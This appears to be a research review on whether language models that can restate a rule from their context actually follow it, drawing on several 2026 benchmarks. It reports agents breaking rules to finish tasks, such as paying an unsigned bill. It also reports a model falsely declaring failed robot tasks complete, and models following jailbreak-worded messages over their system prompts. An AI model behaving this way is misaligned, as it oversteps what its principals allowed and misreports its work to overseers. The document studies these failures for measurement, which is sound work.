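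Later work has nevertheless found similar contradictions with better controls. In *PotARCin*, a 2026 study of grid puzzles, models had to infer a rule from a few examples and write it as a computer program. The program could then be checked against the model's other answers without a person having to judge whether they agreed. The study reports that its five models often contradicted a rule they had programmed correctly, though some of its estimates rest on small samples. These rules were new to the models, like the ones in a team's instruction file, whereas haiku would have appeared many times in their training data.

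There is also some evidence that models and people go wrong differently. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and three models gave for their solutions to grid puzzles. Both sometimes reached the right solution by a rule the puzzle's designer hadn't intended. When models did this, they referred to objects in the grid noticeably less than when they used the intended rule, but people showed no such drop.

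*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gives an example closer to programming. Models had to spot definitions that the researchers had falsified. In some cases, a model accepted a false definition even though its written reasoning contained the information that showed it was wrong.

These studies undermine the inference that a model that can state a rule understands what it requires. None of them measured whether a model keeps a standing instruction while it works. Understanding a rule doesn't guarantee following it, since even a colleague who understands a rule about running tests may skip them.

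### Is reliable behaviour enough?

A practical team might find most of these distinctions unnecessary. If the tests run before every commit, month after month, the team might think there is nothing more to "following the rule". The philosophers partly support this view. Ryle looked for the boy's knowledge of chess in his moves on the board, Wittgenstein called obeying a rule a practice, and Quine wanted any hidden guidance to show up in observable dispositions.

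The view has the advantage of directing attention to things the team can check, but it needs a great deal of evidence. A week of commits fits many rules besides the one in the file. The model may be running the tests before every commit, only before commits that change code, or only when the tests finish quickly. If every commit that week changed code and the tests were fast, all three rules would produce the same record. To tell them apart, the team needs to see what the model does when a commit changes only the documentation, and when the tests take an hour.

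It also matters what the model would do if the rule were different. Suppose the team decides that documentation changes no longer need testing and edits the file to say so. A model guided by the file should stop running the tests for those commits, while a model acting from habit will keep running them. This difference matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because the two models act differently after the edit.

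## Do models that can state a rule follow it?

Researchers have to measure both recall and adherence in the same run to find out whether one predicts the other. They ask the model to state the rule, let it work, and check whether the work matches its answer. Several studies from 2026 do this or come close to it. In most of them, the models nearly always stated the rule correctly, but how often they followed it ranged from almost never to almost always.

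### Research plans that depart from the brief

The most direct test is DriftBench, a benchmark from *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026). It tests whether models keep following a written brief while a user repeatedly asks for improvements.

Each of its 38 briefs contains a research question, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. One brief is for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy predicts measles outbreaks in US counties. One of its hard constraints excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, and one of its banned moves is using social-media posts to measure hesitancy. The system prompt tells the model to track the constraints, to refuse any refinement that would violate one, and to end every answer with a checklist.

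In the pressure condition, the model first proposes a study. Over the next four turns, the user asks it to make the idea "more novel and more publishable", strengthen the design, add one more component and tighten the causal story. The model writes the final proposal in the sixth turn. The user never asks it to drop a constraint. For comparison, the model also writes a proposal in a single reply, in a conversation where the user only says "Continue." between the first and last turns, and in a pressure conversation with two pauses to review the brief. Kruthof ran seven models twice on each brief in each condition, which gave 2,116 usable runs.

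To measure recall, the test software copies the conversation after each of the first five turns and, in the copy, asks the model to reproduce the research question, the constraints and the banned moves word for word. The question can't act as a reminder because this is a forked probe, so neither the question nor the answer enters the original conversation. The probe is much more demanding than a canary question because it covers every rule, but it only tests whether the model can find and reproduce the rules while the brief is still in its context window.

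A model passes the probe if it gets at least 80% of the items right, and only the final probe, after the fifth turn, counts. The model passed the final probe in all 1,423 multi-turn runs where its answer fitted within the length limit. The limit cut off many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but that model got every item right when Kruthof repeated its final probes with a higher limit. One result changed when Claude Opus 4.6 re-marked 304 of the final probes and accepted only near-verbatim answers, so lenient marking doesn't explain the passes either.

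Another language model judges adherence by scoring the final proposal from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means the proposal respects every hard constraint, 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and 2 or below means a clear violation. The knows-but-violates rate is the share of pressure runs in which the tested model passed the final probe but its proposal scored below 4. "Knows" here means only that the model restated the rules correctly.

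Kruthof had two models judge the same proposals, with very different results:

| Model | Knows-but-violates rate, judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

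These models look equally reliable on the probe, but by Opus's scores, GPT-5.4 respected every constraint in about 92% of its pressure runs and Llama-3.3-70B in about 7%. GPT-5.4 scored best under both judges, so its lead doesn't depend on grading its own work. The two judges' scores put different models last, and Kruthof has withdrawn an earlier claim that Sonnet 4.6 was the worst.

In the measles brief, for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's first proposal set the minimum county population at 1,000 instead of 10,000. When asked for the constraints in a probe after the fifth turn, the model correctly gave 10,000, but its final proposal one turn later still used 1,000.

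The same run also shows a weakness in the pass mark. The model gave the figure as 1,000 even in its answers to the probes after the second and fourth turns. Each answer had eight of nine items correct, so it would still have passed at 89%. A run can therefore count as "knows but violates" even when the model misstates the rule it breaks. This can't have happened often in the final probes, because nearly all the complete answers were perfect even under the strict marking.

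### How serious were the failures?

The knows-but-violates rate is strict because a single stretched constraint fails a run. With Opus as the judge, 91.1% of the failing runs scored exactly 3, meaning a constraint was stretched but none was clearly violated. GPT-5.4 scored about a third of its failing runs below 3. When Kruthof told a judge to be sceptical, it scored 87% of them below 3. These scores don't show how many of the failures a user would mind.

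The failures look milder when counted by constraint instead of by run. Opus also checked each proposal one constraint at a time. In proposals written under pressure, it marked between 2.6% and 15.2% of a brief's hard constraints as stretched or violated, depending on the model. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest figure.

However, four human raters, including Kruthof, found violations that the judge had missed. They labelled the constraints in a sample of proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. They found at least one outright violation in 15 of 41 pressure proposals and in 2 of 26 proposals written in a single reply. Among 486 constraints that both the raters and the judge had labelled, the raters marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none. The raters disagreed a good deal among themselves, and in one set of 55 proposals, one flagged 31 violations and another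 flagged 86. Still, their labels suggest that outright violations occurred in a sizeable minority of pressure runs.

The measles proposal suggests that Opus graded too leniently. Opus gave it 3 for adherence, the score for a stretched constraint, although the proposal's minimum of 1,000 residents plainly allows counties that the brief excludes.

The judges' scores agree much better on the effect of pressure. When models went from a single reply to a conversation with pressure, average adherence fell from 3.77 to 3.45 as scored by Opus and from 3.24 to 2.90 as scored by GPT-5.4. But pressure doesn't account for every failure. Kruthof had Opus score each turn separately for two of the models. Flash-Lite's first proposal fell short in 42% of runs, before the user had asked for any improvement. The share rose to 79% after the first request and 87% by the fifth turn. For GPT-5.4, the share never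 exceeded 21%.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a coding agent. Kruthof ran a small pilot with ten programming briefs and three models, and the knows-but-violates rates were similar to the earlier ones, at 80% for Flash-Lite, 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for GPT-5.4-mini. But Flash-Lite also fell short in 19 of 20 single replies, so pressure could hardly have made it worse, and no coding run scored low enough to count as a clear violation. Kruthof doesn't claim that the finding generalises to code. The models tested are also older than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

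### Did reviewing the brief help?

If models depart from a brief because they lose track of it, having them review it partway through should help. In DriftBench's checkpointed condition, the model reviewed the brief after the second and fourth turns. The review stayed in the conversation, unlike the forked probe, so it could influence the rest of the work.

| Model | Knows-but-violates rate under pressure | With checkpoints |
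|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet's proposals and Opus judged the others, so the figures are best compared across each row. Qwen3-235B improved noticeably, while the two Gemini models and Llama barely changed. Sonnet's figures probably understate its improvement, because a length limit cut off many of its final proposals. Of its complete proposals, all 26 fell short under pressure, compared with 11 of 20 with checkpoints.

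The human raters saw little benefit from the checkpoints overall. They found an outright violation in 10 of 28 checkpointed proposals (36%), almost the same share as under pressure alone. A team that asks its agent to repeat the rules halfway through a session might therefore get better adherence from one model but only a correct restatement of the rules from another.

### When keeping the rule means not finishing

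A good enough proposal could satisfy every constraint in DriftBench, but *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent choose between the rule and the task. In each of its 97 office scenarios, the agent can't complete the work without breaking a rule. For example, a user might ask it to pay a batch of bills when one payment lacks a required signature. The agent can keep the rule only by leaving that payment alone and reporting that the job is incomplete. The user has no authority to waive the rule, and both the user and the people who could approve the payment are away.

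Each scenario comes in three versions. In the first, the rule is in an internal document that the agent is told to consult. In the second, the user states the same rule in the request. The third is a control with no rule, and the circumstances permit the action. Without this control, an agent that never acts would look perfectly obedient.

Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, in 13,968 runs. They ran each of the two versions that contained a rule with and without an instruction to persist. In the persistence condition, they told the agent to continue until the work was complete, and the harness sent it back to the task up to six times if it stopped early. A program then checked whether the agent had changed the item that the rule protected. This avoids DriftBench's difficulty with judges, because a program can check directly whether the payment went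 out.

The average violation rates were:

| Where the agent got the rule | No instruction to persist | Instruction to persist |
|---|---|---|
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Lee and colleagues didn't ask the agents to state the rule, but they had two ways to tell whether an agent had it. The first was to check whether the text had reached the model, which corresponds to what a canary question checks. With the instruction to persist, agents violated a rule stated in a document 1,016 times. In 98.3% of these cases, the harness had displayed the rule to the agent before the agent first used any of the tools for the job.

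The second was to look for the rule in the agent's own writing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the transcripts of 98 such violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. This is arguably better evidence of recall than a correct answer to a question, because the agent produced the rule unprompted, during the task it applied to. But the 98 cases aren't typical of all violations, because they came from tasks in which the same model had kept the rule when nobody told it to persist.

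The rule's position matters just as much for canary questions. With the instruction to persist, agents broke the same rule five times as often when it came from a document as when it came in the user's request. Without that instruction, the gap still appeared for all 12 models, though for some it was tiny. An instruction file such as CLAUDE.md falls between the two, because Claude Code delivers it as a message, like the user's request, but its rules are separate from the task, as they are in a document. Applying either rate to it would be a mistake.

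### The models that rarely broke a rule

The averages combine two distinct groups of models. Without the instruction to persist, six models broke between 50% and 66% of the rules in documents, and the other six broke between 0.5% and 6.2%. The table below shows three models from each group. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for runs with the instruction to persist.

| Model | Took the action when no rule forbade it | Broke a rule in a document | Broke a rule from the user |
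|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.4% | 64.9%, 89.7% | 12.9%, 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8% | 66.0%, 80.9% | 1.5%, 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.6% | 50.0%, 72.2% | 5.2%, 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.8% | 5.7%, 14.4% | 0.5%, 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89.7% | 3.1%, 1.5% | 0.0%, 1.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.3% | 0.5%, 1.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

GLM 5.3 has the best record. In 194 tasks with the rule in a document, it broke the rule once without the instruction to persist and twice with it. It never broke a rule that the user had stated. It took the same kind of action in 94.3% of tasks where no rule forbade it, so general caution or inability doesn't explain its compliance. Its behaviour depended on whether the rule was there, which is the kind of observable difference Quine required before saying that a rule guides behaviour.

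The control also shows that a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, kept some rules only because it never got far enough in the task to break them. It took the permitted action in only 63.9% of tasks and often didn't use the work tools at all.

These rates don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Lee and colleagues designed every task with a rule so that the rule conflicted with the goal, whereas running the tests before a commit usually just takes a programmer some time. They also used a single harness, ran each combination of model, task and condition once, and tested no proprietary models. The low rates are more striking given that conflict, but a team can't assume that a model that did well here will do as well with the team's own rules.

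### Ignoring a rule or failing at the task

In the cases so far, the model failed by producing something the rule forbade. In many tasks, a model can also fail while trying to follow the rule. For example, an agent that can't start the test program might report the problem and commit nothing. The task is incomplete, but the agent hasn't broken the testing rule.

This distinction matters for interpreting *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports some of the widest gaps between knowing a rule and succeeding at the task. Its 160 tasks, 110 on a computer and 50 for a simulated two-armed robot, each have an arbitrary rule that the agent can learn only from a text description or a video demonstration.

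Every task also comes in three rule versions, which share the goal and the starting situation but require different behaviour. In one task, the agent submits a document whose title must be formatted as "[r8] Title", "Title [r8]" or "r8 - Title", depending on the version. An agent that formats titles the same way regardless of the rule can succeed under at most one version.

Before the agent's first action, the software opens a separate branch of the conversation and gives the agent a multiple-choice question about the rule. The answer never reaches the run, so this is another forked probe. This test is easier than DriftBench's because the correct answer is among the options, and an agent may recognise a rule it couldn't have stated.

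Liu and colleagues asked three models the question on a sample of 54 tasks, using video demonstrations and all three versions of each rule. GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly and succeeded in 57.7% of the matching runs. On the robot tasks, it answered 98.0% of the questions correctly and succeeded in 19.6% of the matching runs. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly and succeeded in 5.9% of the matching runs.

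In one of the five robot runs, Astra had to load four blocks into a box in a particular order of colours. It answered the question correctly and picked up the right block first, but the block didn't settle into place. After several attempts to grasp it again, Astra gave up and reported that it couldn't correct the block's position. It followed the rule as far as it could, so it would be wrong to conclude that it disregarded the rule in four of the five runs.

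In the main experiment, Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs instead of declaring the task complete. Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged the outcome more often, declaring the task complete in 56% of its failures. Together with the near-perfect answers, these figures suggest that most of the robot failures came from a lack of skill, though they don't prove that either model was trying to follow the rule.

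The computer failures are harder to classify. In the medium and hard tasks, the rule governs one step of a longer piece of work, and a mistake at any step makes the run a failure. Liu and colleagues gave failed runs partial credit for getting the rule-governed step at least partly right, but only 27% of Astra's failed computer runs earned any. In the others, the agent may have applied the rule wrongly or made a mistake before reaching that step.

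Models probably had the skill to follow at least some of the rules they broke. In one task, the agent must label programming problems by difficulty. Models followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID number was odd or even. Telling odd from even is no harder than counting examples, so the models could presumably follow either rule.

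### How much the rule changed behaviour

ICLWorld's results are also strong evidence that models do follow rules from their context. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 81.8% of the 110 computer tasks, whether it learned the rule from text or from video. It succeeded in 97.2% of the easy ones when the rule was given as text. When three other models attempted a sample of the computer tasks with no rule, none succeeded in more than 8.1%. Opus could hardly have reached 81.8% by guessing, so it must have been acting on the rules.

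Liu and colleagues tested Opus on only one of the three rule versions, and it wasn't among the models that answered the rule questions, so there is no measure of recall to compare with its 82%. Its success on robot tasks was far lower, at 26% with text rules and 28% with video.

Astra has results for all three versions. It succeeded in 48.6% of the sampled computer tasks under each of the first two and 75.7% under the third, but solved only 37.8% under all three. Liu and colleagues rightly warn that testing a single rule per task overestimates reliability. In 14 of the 37 tasks, Astra succeeded under the third version but failed under at least one of the others, so a team that had tried only the third would have been too optimistic. However, Astra solved only 18 tasks under the first version, so it could have solved at most 18 under all three. It solved 14, adapting its behaviour to each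 new rule.

*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark for robots, distinguishes choosing the wrong action from performing the right one badly. It tested nine models that control robot arms and gave each two scores: an intent score for whether the robot goes for the right object or place, even if it then fumbles, and an execution score for whether it completes the movement.

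In one set of tasks, the instruction identified an object by its position, such as to the left of another object. A model called π0.5 had an intent score of 99.1% in layouts like those it had trained on, but only 45.5% when the researchers swapped the objects and kept the instruction the same. Its execution score fell by about as much, from 98.5% to 43.8%, so the robot could still perform the movements and failed mostly because it chose the wrong target. Astra had the opposite problem with the block.

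Guo and colleagues also asked π0.5 questions about what it could see. Even where it answered correctly, about half of the attempts ended in the wrong behaviour, though it got only 3 of 20 questions right, so that figure rests on very few cases. A stronger language model got 19 of the 20 right, but a robot controller built on it also did badly in rearranged scenes. These are specialised models, and the questions were about the scene, not a rule, so the results are only indirect evidence about loaded instructions. They do show why researchers should check before blaming clumsiness when a model answers correctly and then fails the task.

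### How well does recall predict adherence?

On this evidence, correctly stating a rule is a poor predictor of following it, mainly because almost every model can state the rule. In DriftBench, every run with a complete final answer passed the probe, so passing couldn't show in which runs the model would later stretch or violate a constraint.

The earlier calculation assumed that a model with the file would run the tests 60% of the time. These studies suggest that the real figure can vary widely. Among DriftBench runs with correct recall, the share that respected every constraint ranged from 7% to 92% under one judge and from 1% to 58% under the other. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents told to persist followed a rule from a document in 10% to 99% of tasks. If an unfamiliar model answers a team's question correctly, the rate at which it follows the rule could still be anywhere in these ranges.

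Incorrect recall is more informative than correct recall. Liu and colleagues found that agents succeeded in at most 6% of cases after answering the rule question wrongly. In tasks whose rules nobody could guess, understanding the rule was nearly necessary for success, but far from sufficient. Astra missed only 4 of 162 questions, however, so there were few wrong answers to learn from.

Other factors predicted adherence much better than recall did. The choice of model made the largest difference in both DriftBench and *Unfinished-Bench*, and whether the user had stated the rule also mattered a great deal in *Unfinished-Bench*.

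Whether a model follows a rule also depends on the kind of rule. GLM-5.3-Flash broke a rule in a document in only 5.2% of its *Unfinished-Bench* tasks, even when instructed to persist. In ICLWorld's main experiment, the same model succeeded in 35.5% of computer tasks with text rules and in none of the robot tasks. These results are compatible because an agent can obey a prohibition by leaving something alone, whereas following a rule that requires an action also takes the skill to perform it. DriftBench shows a similar pattern. Kruthof had a language model sort its constraints by type, and across all conditions the proposals stretched or violated 2.5% of prohibitions but 19.8% of limits on resources such as budgets.

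The team in the running example has rules of both kinds. Its model could therefore recite the migrations rule and the testing rule equally well but still be much more likely to break the testing rule.

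## Why can stating a rule and acting on it come apart?

When a model is asked about a rule, the question identifies the rule and the model only has to state it. To follow the same rule while working, the model has to recognize that it applies, give it more weight than other things in the context, and do both again at every later step where the rule applies.

### Copying a rule and applying it

A language model uses its context through attention. To produce each token, it compares its current internal state with a representation of every earlier token, gives each earlier token a weight, and mixes in information from each in proportion to its weight. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the others. Components called attention heads run many of these comparisons in parallel. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) cites research that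 found a small set of heads that copy text from the context.

Suppose someone asks the model in the running example, "What does the file say about the migrations folder?" The words "migrations folder" also appear in the rule, so they increase the attention weight on that line. Once the model has written "Never", the copying heads can copy the next word, "edit", and continue to the end of the line. This account is simplified, but it shows how the model can answer correctly without working out which actions the rule forbids.

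Suppose a user writes, "Sign-ups fail because the phone column is too short. Please fix it." The message doesn't mention migrations. The model finds the script that created the column, and the quickest fix is to change one number in it. To follow the rule, the model has to recognise that the rule forbids this edit. The script's path includes the word "migrations", which may draw attention to the rule, but by then the model may already have settled on a plan. A command that renames a column throughout the project could change every old script without containing the word "migrations".

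The model must also follow a rule every time it applies, whereas a canary question tests it only once, on an easy occasion. If the model follows the rule 98% of the time, and each occasion is independent, its chance of getting through 50 occasions without a violation is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) draws on research that divides it into forming an intention, retaining it, initiating the action at the right time and carrying it out. A canary question tests only whether the model has retained the rule.

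Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, compared retention with unprompted action in the same conversations. In one, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and later writes, "I've arrived." The model should remind the user about the cello. In a matched test, the researchers added a direct question to the same conversation, such as where the cello was. The best models answered about 98% of the direct questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. They gave the reminders less reliably:

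| Model | Correct reminders, short conversation | Short conversation, with another request in the last message | Conversation of 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 93% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98% | 92% | 93% |

In three of the five task types, more than 94% of the final messages shared no content words with the earlier remark. In another type, based on rules the user had stated, the final message usually repeated some of the rule's words, and the models did unusually well. This supports the idea that a model finds a rule more easily when part of the current message resembles it.

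The comparison doesn't directly test loaded instructions. The users made passing remarks and never asked for a reminder, so a model that stayed silent broke no rule. GPT-5.2 also scored high partly because it tends to remind users too often. When the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time.

### An experiment on reporting and using a fact

Steele and colleagues examined whether small models use the same internal features to report a fact and to reason with it. Each text stated an object's colour and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Without any intervention, Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion weights, applied the rule correctly every time.

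A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state. A subspace is a small set of directions within that state, and researchers can change the state along those directions while leaving the rest alone. To find a subspace that controls an answer, they proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on two texts, for example one with a blue cup and one with a red cup.
2. In the blue-cup run, they replace the part of the state that lies along some candidate directions with the same part from the red-cup run.
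3. They adjust the directions, leaving the model's weights fixed, until this swap makes the model give the red-cup answer.
4. They test the swap on texts that they didn't use to find the directions.

Steele and colleagues did this once to change the colour the model reported and once to change the person it chose:

| Model | What the researchers trained the swap to change | Reported colour changed | Chosen person changed |
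|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Person | 29% | 100% |

After the first swap, Qwen reported that the blue cup was red but still gave it to Anna, as the rule requires for a blue cup. The second swap made it choose Ben, although it still reported the original colour in about two-thirds of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the chosen person about half the time. A third model, Pythia-2.8b, couldn't apply the sorting rule in the first place, so its results don't count for or against the finding.

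Each figure comes from a single training run. In a related test on Qwen, swapping along a random direction changed 58% of answers, so the swap itself may explain part of the 100% figures, though not the 0%. The method may also find directions that can control an answer but that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that the two subspaces lie at a wide angle to each other.

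The experiment separated two uses of a fact, the cup's colour, but nobody asked the model to state the sorting rule, so it didn't separate stating a rule from obeying it. The models were also small, the rule took one step to apply, and Qwen handled both tasks correctly until the researchers intervened. The result makes it plausible that a rule's text could affect a model's answers without affecting its actions, but doesn't show that this happens in a coding session.

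The split also appeared, in a milder form, in tests without any intervention. Given eight objects with stated colours, GPT-4.1 and several other large models reported every colour correctly. When they had to derive the colours from a rule, they got 90% to 100% right, while Llama-8B got 31%.

A model can also act on a rule that it can't state, like Ryle's second chess player. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave five common ingredients out of its recipes. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of 0.48 of the five before training and only 0.16 or 0.07 afterward, depending on the training method.

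Part of this may be an artefact of the training, which also made the model less likely to mention these ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use. The model may have learned to avoid the words everywhere, including in its answers about what it avoids. Also, this rule was in the model's weights, whereas a loaded rule is in the context, where the model can copy it.

### Long contexts

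None of this explains why a particular model breaks a particular rule. Kruthof describes his DriftBench result as observational and leaves the mechanism open. Possible causes include a long context, competing work, the source of the rule and pressure from the latest message. Some people also suspect that training rewards what a model says more than what it does. An explanation of the DriftBench results has to cover both why a model breaks a rule and why it can still state it.

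A long context is the most familiar explanation. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that models drift from their instructions in as few as eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that attention to the system prompt fades as the conversation grows.

Simple arithmetic makes it plausible that instructions receive less attention as the context grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, instructions of P tokens followed by t further tokens would receive a share of P / (P + t). A 50-token instruction file would get 5% of the attention after 950 more tokens and 0.1% after 49,950. Real attention is far from even, so the actual figures will differ.

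Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the fading in small models with at most 1.5 billion weights. He placed two different prompts before the same passage and tracked how the difference between the model's internal states shrank along it. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference was roughly proportional to the distance into the passage raised to a power between −0.55 and −0.7, so between a fifth and just over a quarter of it remained after ten times as much text. However, the passages were unrelated to the prompts, whereas a coding session may keep returning to matters that a rule covers.

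Xiang also tested whether a model follows an instruction better when it pays more attention to it. He told a model with half a billion weights to answer only in French and artificially increased its attention to that instruction. The share of long answers entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. In eight-turn conversations with a larger model, the share entirely in French rose from 78% to between 84% and 91%, but with only 32 conversations per condition, that difference could be due to chance. In long single answers from the larger model, the boost also raised the share whose second half discussed the instruction itself, from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

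Fading attention alone doesn't predict that a model will recall a rule but fail to follow it, because the rule makes up the same small share of the context whether the next message is a question or a task. But a question that names the rule can draw attention back to it, while a task that doesn't name it may not. Together, these two effects predict the pattern in *TriggerBench*, where long conversations reduced reminders but barely affected answers to direct questions. This explanation remains a conjecture for instruction files, because none of these studies changed a model's attention to a rule and then measured both recall and adherence.

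A rule's position in the context is a weaker explanation. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) cites research showing that how well models retrieve information from a long prompt depends on where it appears. A badly placed rule should therefore be harder both to recall and to follow. Position could explain why a model fails at both, but not why it recites a rule perfectly and still breaks it.

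Studies also disagree about whether adherence keeps falling as a conversation continues. *Rhea* (2025) reports a rapid decline in standard models and almost none in its redesigned attention system. *Drift No More?* (2025) argues that drift fluctuates within limits instead of growing steadily. Conversation length can't explain failures at the start, such as those in Flash-Lite's first proposals in DriftBench.

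### Competing work

A model fixing a fault has to find the cause, write the code and check the result while following its rules, but a model asked only to state a rule has no other work to do. Mittal tested whether extra work makes models less likely to follow an instruction, using o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt included a formatting instruction that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a certain phrase. The models complied 86% to 89% of the time without extra work, but only 67% to 72% of the time when the prompt also included five maths problems.

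The instruction and the extra work were in the same prompt, so a long conversation can't explain the drop. Adding a formatting instruction also lowered the models' accuracy on a multiple-choice exam by 6 to 10 points.

Putting the instruction under a prominent heading and repeating a reminder at the end brought compliance to at least 90%. The reminder may explain only part of this result, because the models also had less to do. The original prompts asked for a piece of writing and the maths problems, while the prompts with a reminder asked only for the maths.

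Adding one maths problem reduced DeepSeek's compliance by 50 points when the instruction was about how to end the reply, but hardly affected it when the instruction was to avoid certain words. Each type of instruction was tested on only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a ban on commas at every token, but can only add a closing phrase at the end of the reply, long after the instruction.

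According to that explanation, the team's testing rule is vulnerable because it requires an action at a particular moment, after a lot of other work. The migrations rule is harder to classify. It is a prohibition, like the ban on commas, but the model may have only one occasion to break it in a session, hours after reading the file.

If models fail to follow an instruction because other work competes with it, they should still recall it well, since a recall question comes without that other work. Mittal didn't ask the models to state the instruction, but *TriggerBench* provides some of the missing evidence. Adding another request to the final message lowered GPT-4.1's rate of correct reminders from 73% to 37%, without removing anything from the context.

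Businesses see similar failures when a model has to answer from documents and follow company rules. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 models 600 business queries, each with relevant documents and instructions on matters such as tone, format and permitted topics. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested, counted the violations. GPT-5 had the fewest, with 660 (about 1.1 per query), and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most, with 1,330 (about 2.2 per query).

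Answering correctly and following the instructions were partly separate abilities. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini answered 87% and 86% of the queries correctly, but violated the instructions 782 and 1,077 times. Tripathi and colleagues suggest that the instructions compete with the documents for attention, but they didn't test this or ask the models to state the instructions. The gap they describe is between general ability and compliance, so it isn't evidence that the models knew the rules they broke.

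### The source of the rule and the latest message

A model may identify a rule, recognize that it applies and still follow someone else's conflicting instruction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in plain prose and to answer in JSON, a data format. One instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. When only one was present, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When both were present, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

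Putting an instruction in the system prompt can make a model more or less likely to follow it, depending on the model. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it came from the system prompt than when both instructions were in the user's message, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often.

This is good evidence that a rule's source affects how well a model follows it, and it fits the difference in *Unfinished-Bench* between rules from documents and rules from users. Such an effect also predicts a recall-adherence gap, in which a model states a rule correctly and still breaks it, because the model can still read a rule it gives low priority. The researchers didn't test recall, though. Their instructions were also mostly about format and style, so the results may not apply to a rule about protecting a database.

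When the user's message was worded as a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its rules, two Llama models followed the system prompt in at most 2% of replies. The three models that gave the system prompt extra weight had no comparable drop. Each test had only one user message, so the tests can't show whether a message has more influence because it is the latest.

Pressure in a coding session is usually less direct. "Get this working before the demo" doesn't contradict the migrations rule, but it makes editing the old script more attractive. DriftBench is closer to this situation. Its results fit the explanation but don't show what changed inside the models.

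### Can internal signals predict which instruction wins?

If a model's internal state shows in advance whether it will follow a rule, researchers could use that state to detect violations that a canary question misses. Heo and colleagues studied internal signals of instruction-following in 2024. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for a signal in the conflicts they studied by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state just before the reply begins.

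On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier based only on which instructions and wordings the prompt contained reached 80%, so the internal state added 17 points. The best probes on two other models reached 95% and 93%.

The researchers then tried to change the outcome by pushing Llama's internal state in a chosen direction. In four conflicts, one direction raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%. A signal that predicts violations can therefore be a poor way to prevent them. Even the first direction had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements they tested.

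Other results suggest caution about using such probes on coding agents. Agarwal's best probe was 84% accurate at predicting which ingredients the model would avoid, but predictions based only on how often the model avoided each ingredient were 77% accurate. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that simple probes predicted success on a task less well when the model reasoned at length before answering. In a coding session, whether the model edits an old migration script may also depend on files that it hasn't read when the session starts. The team would therefore need to take probe readings throughout the session, which requires access to internal states that users of commercial models generally don't have.

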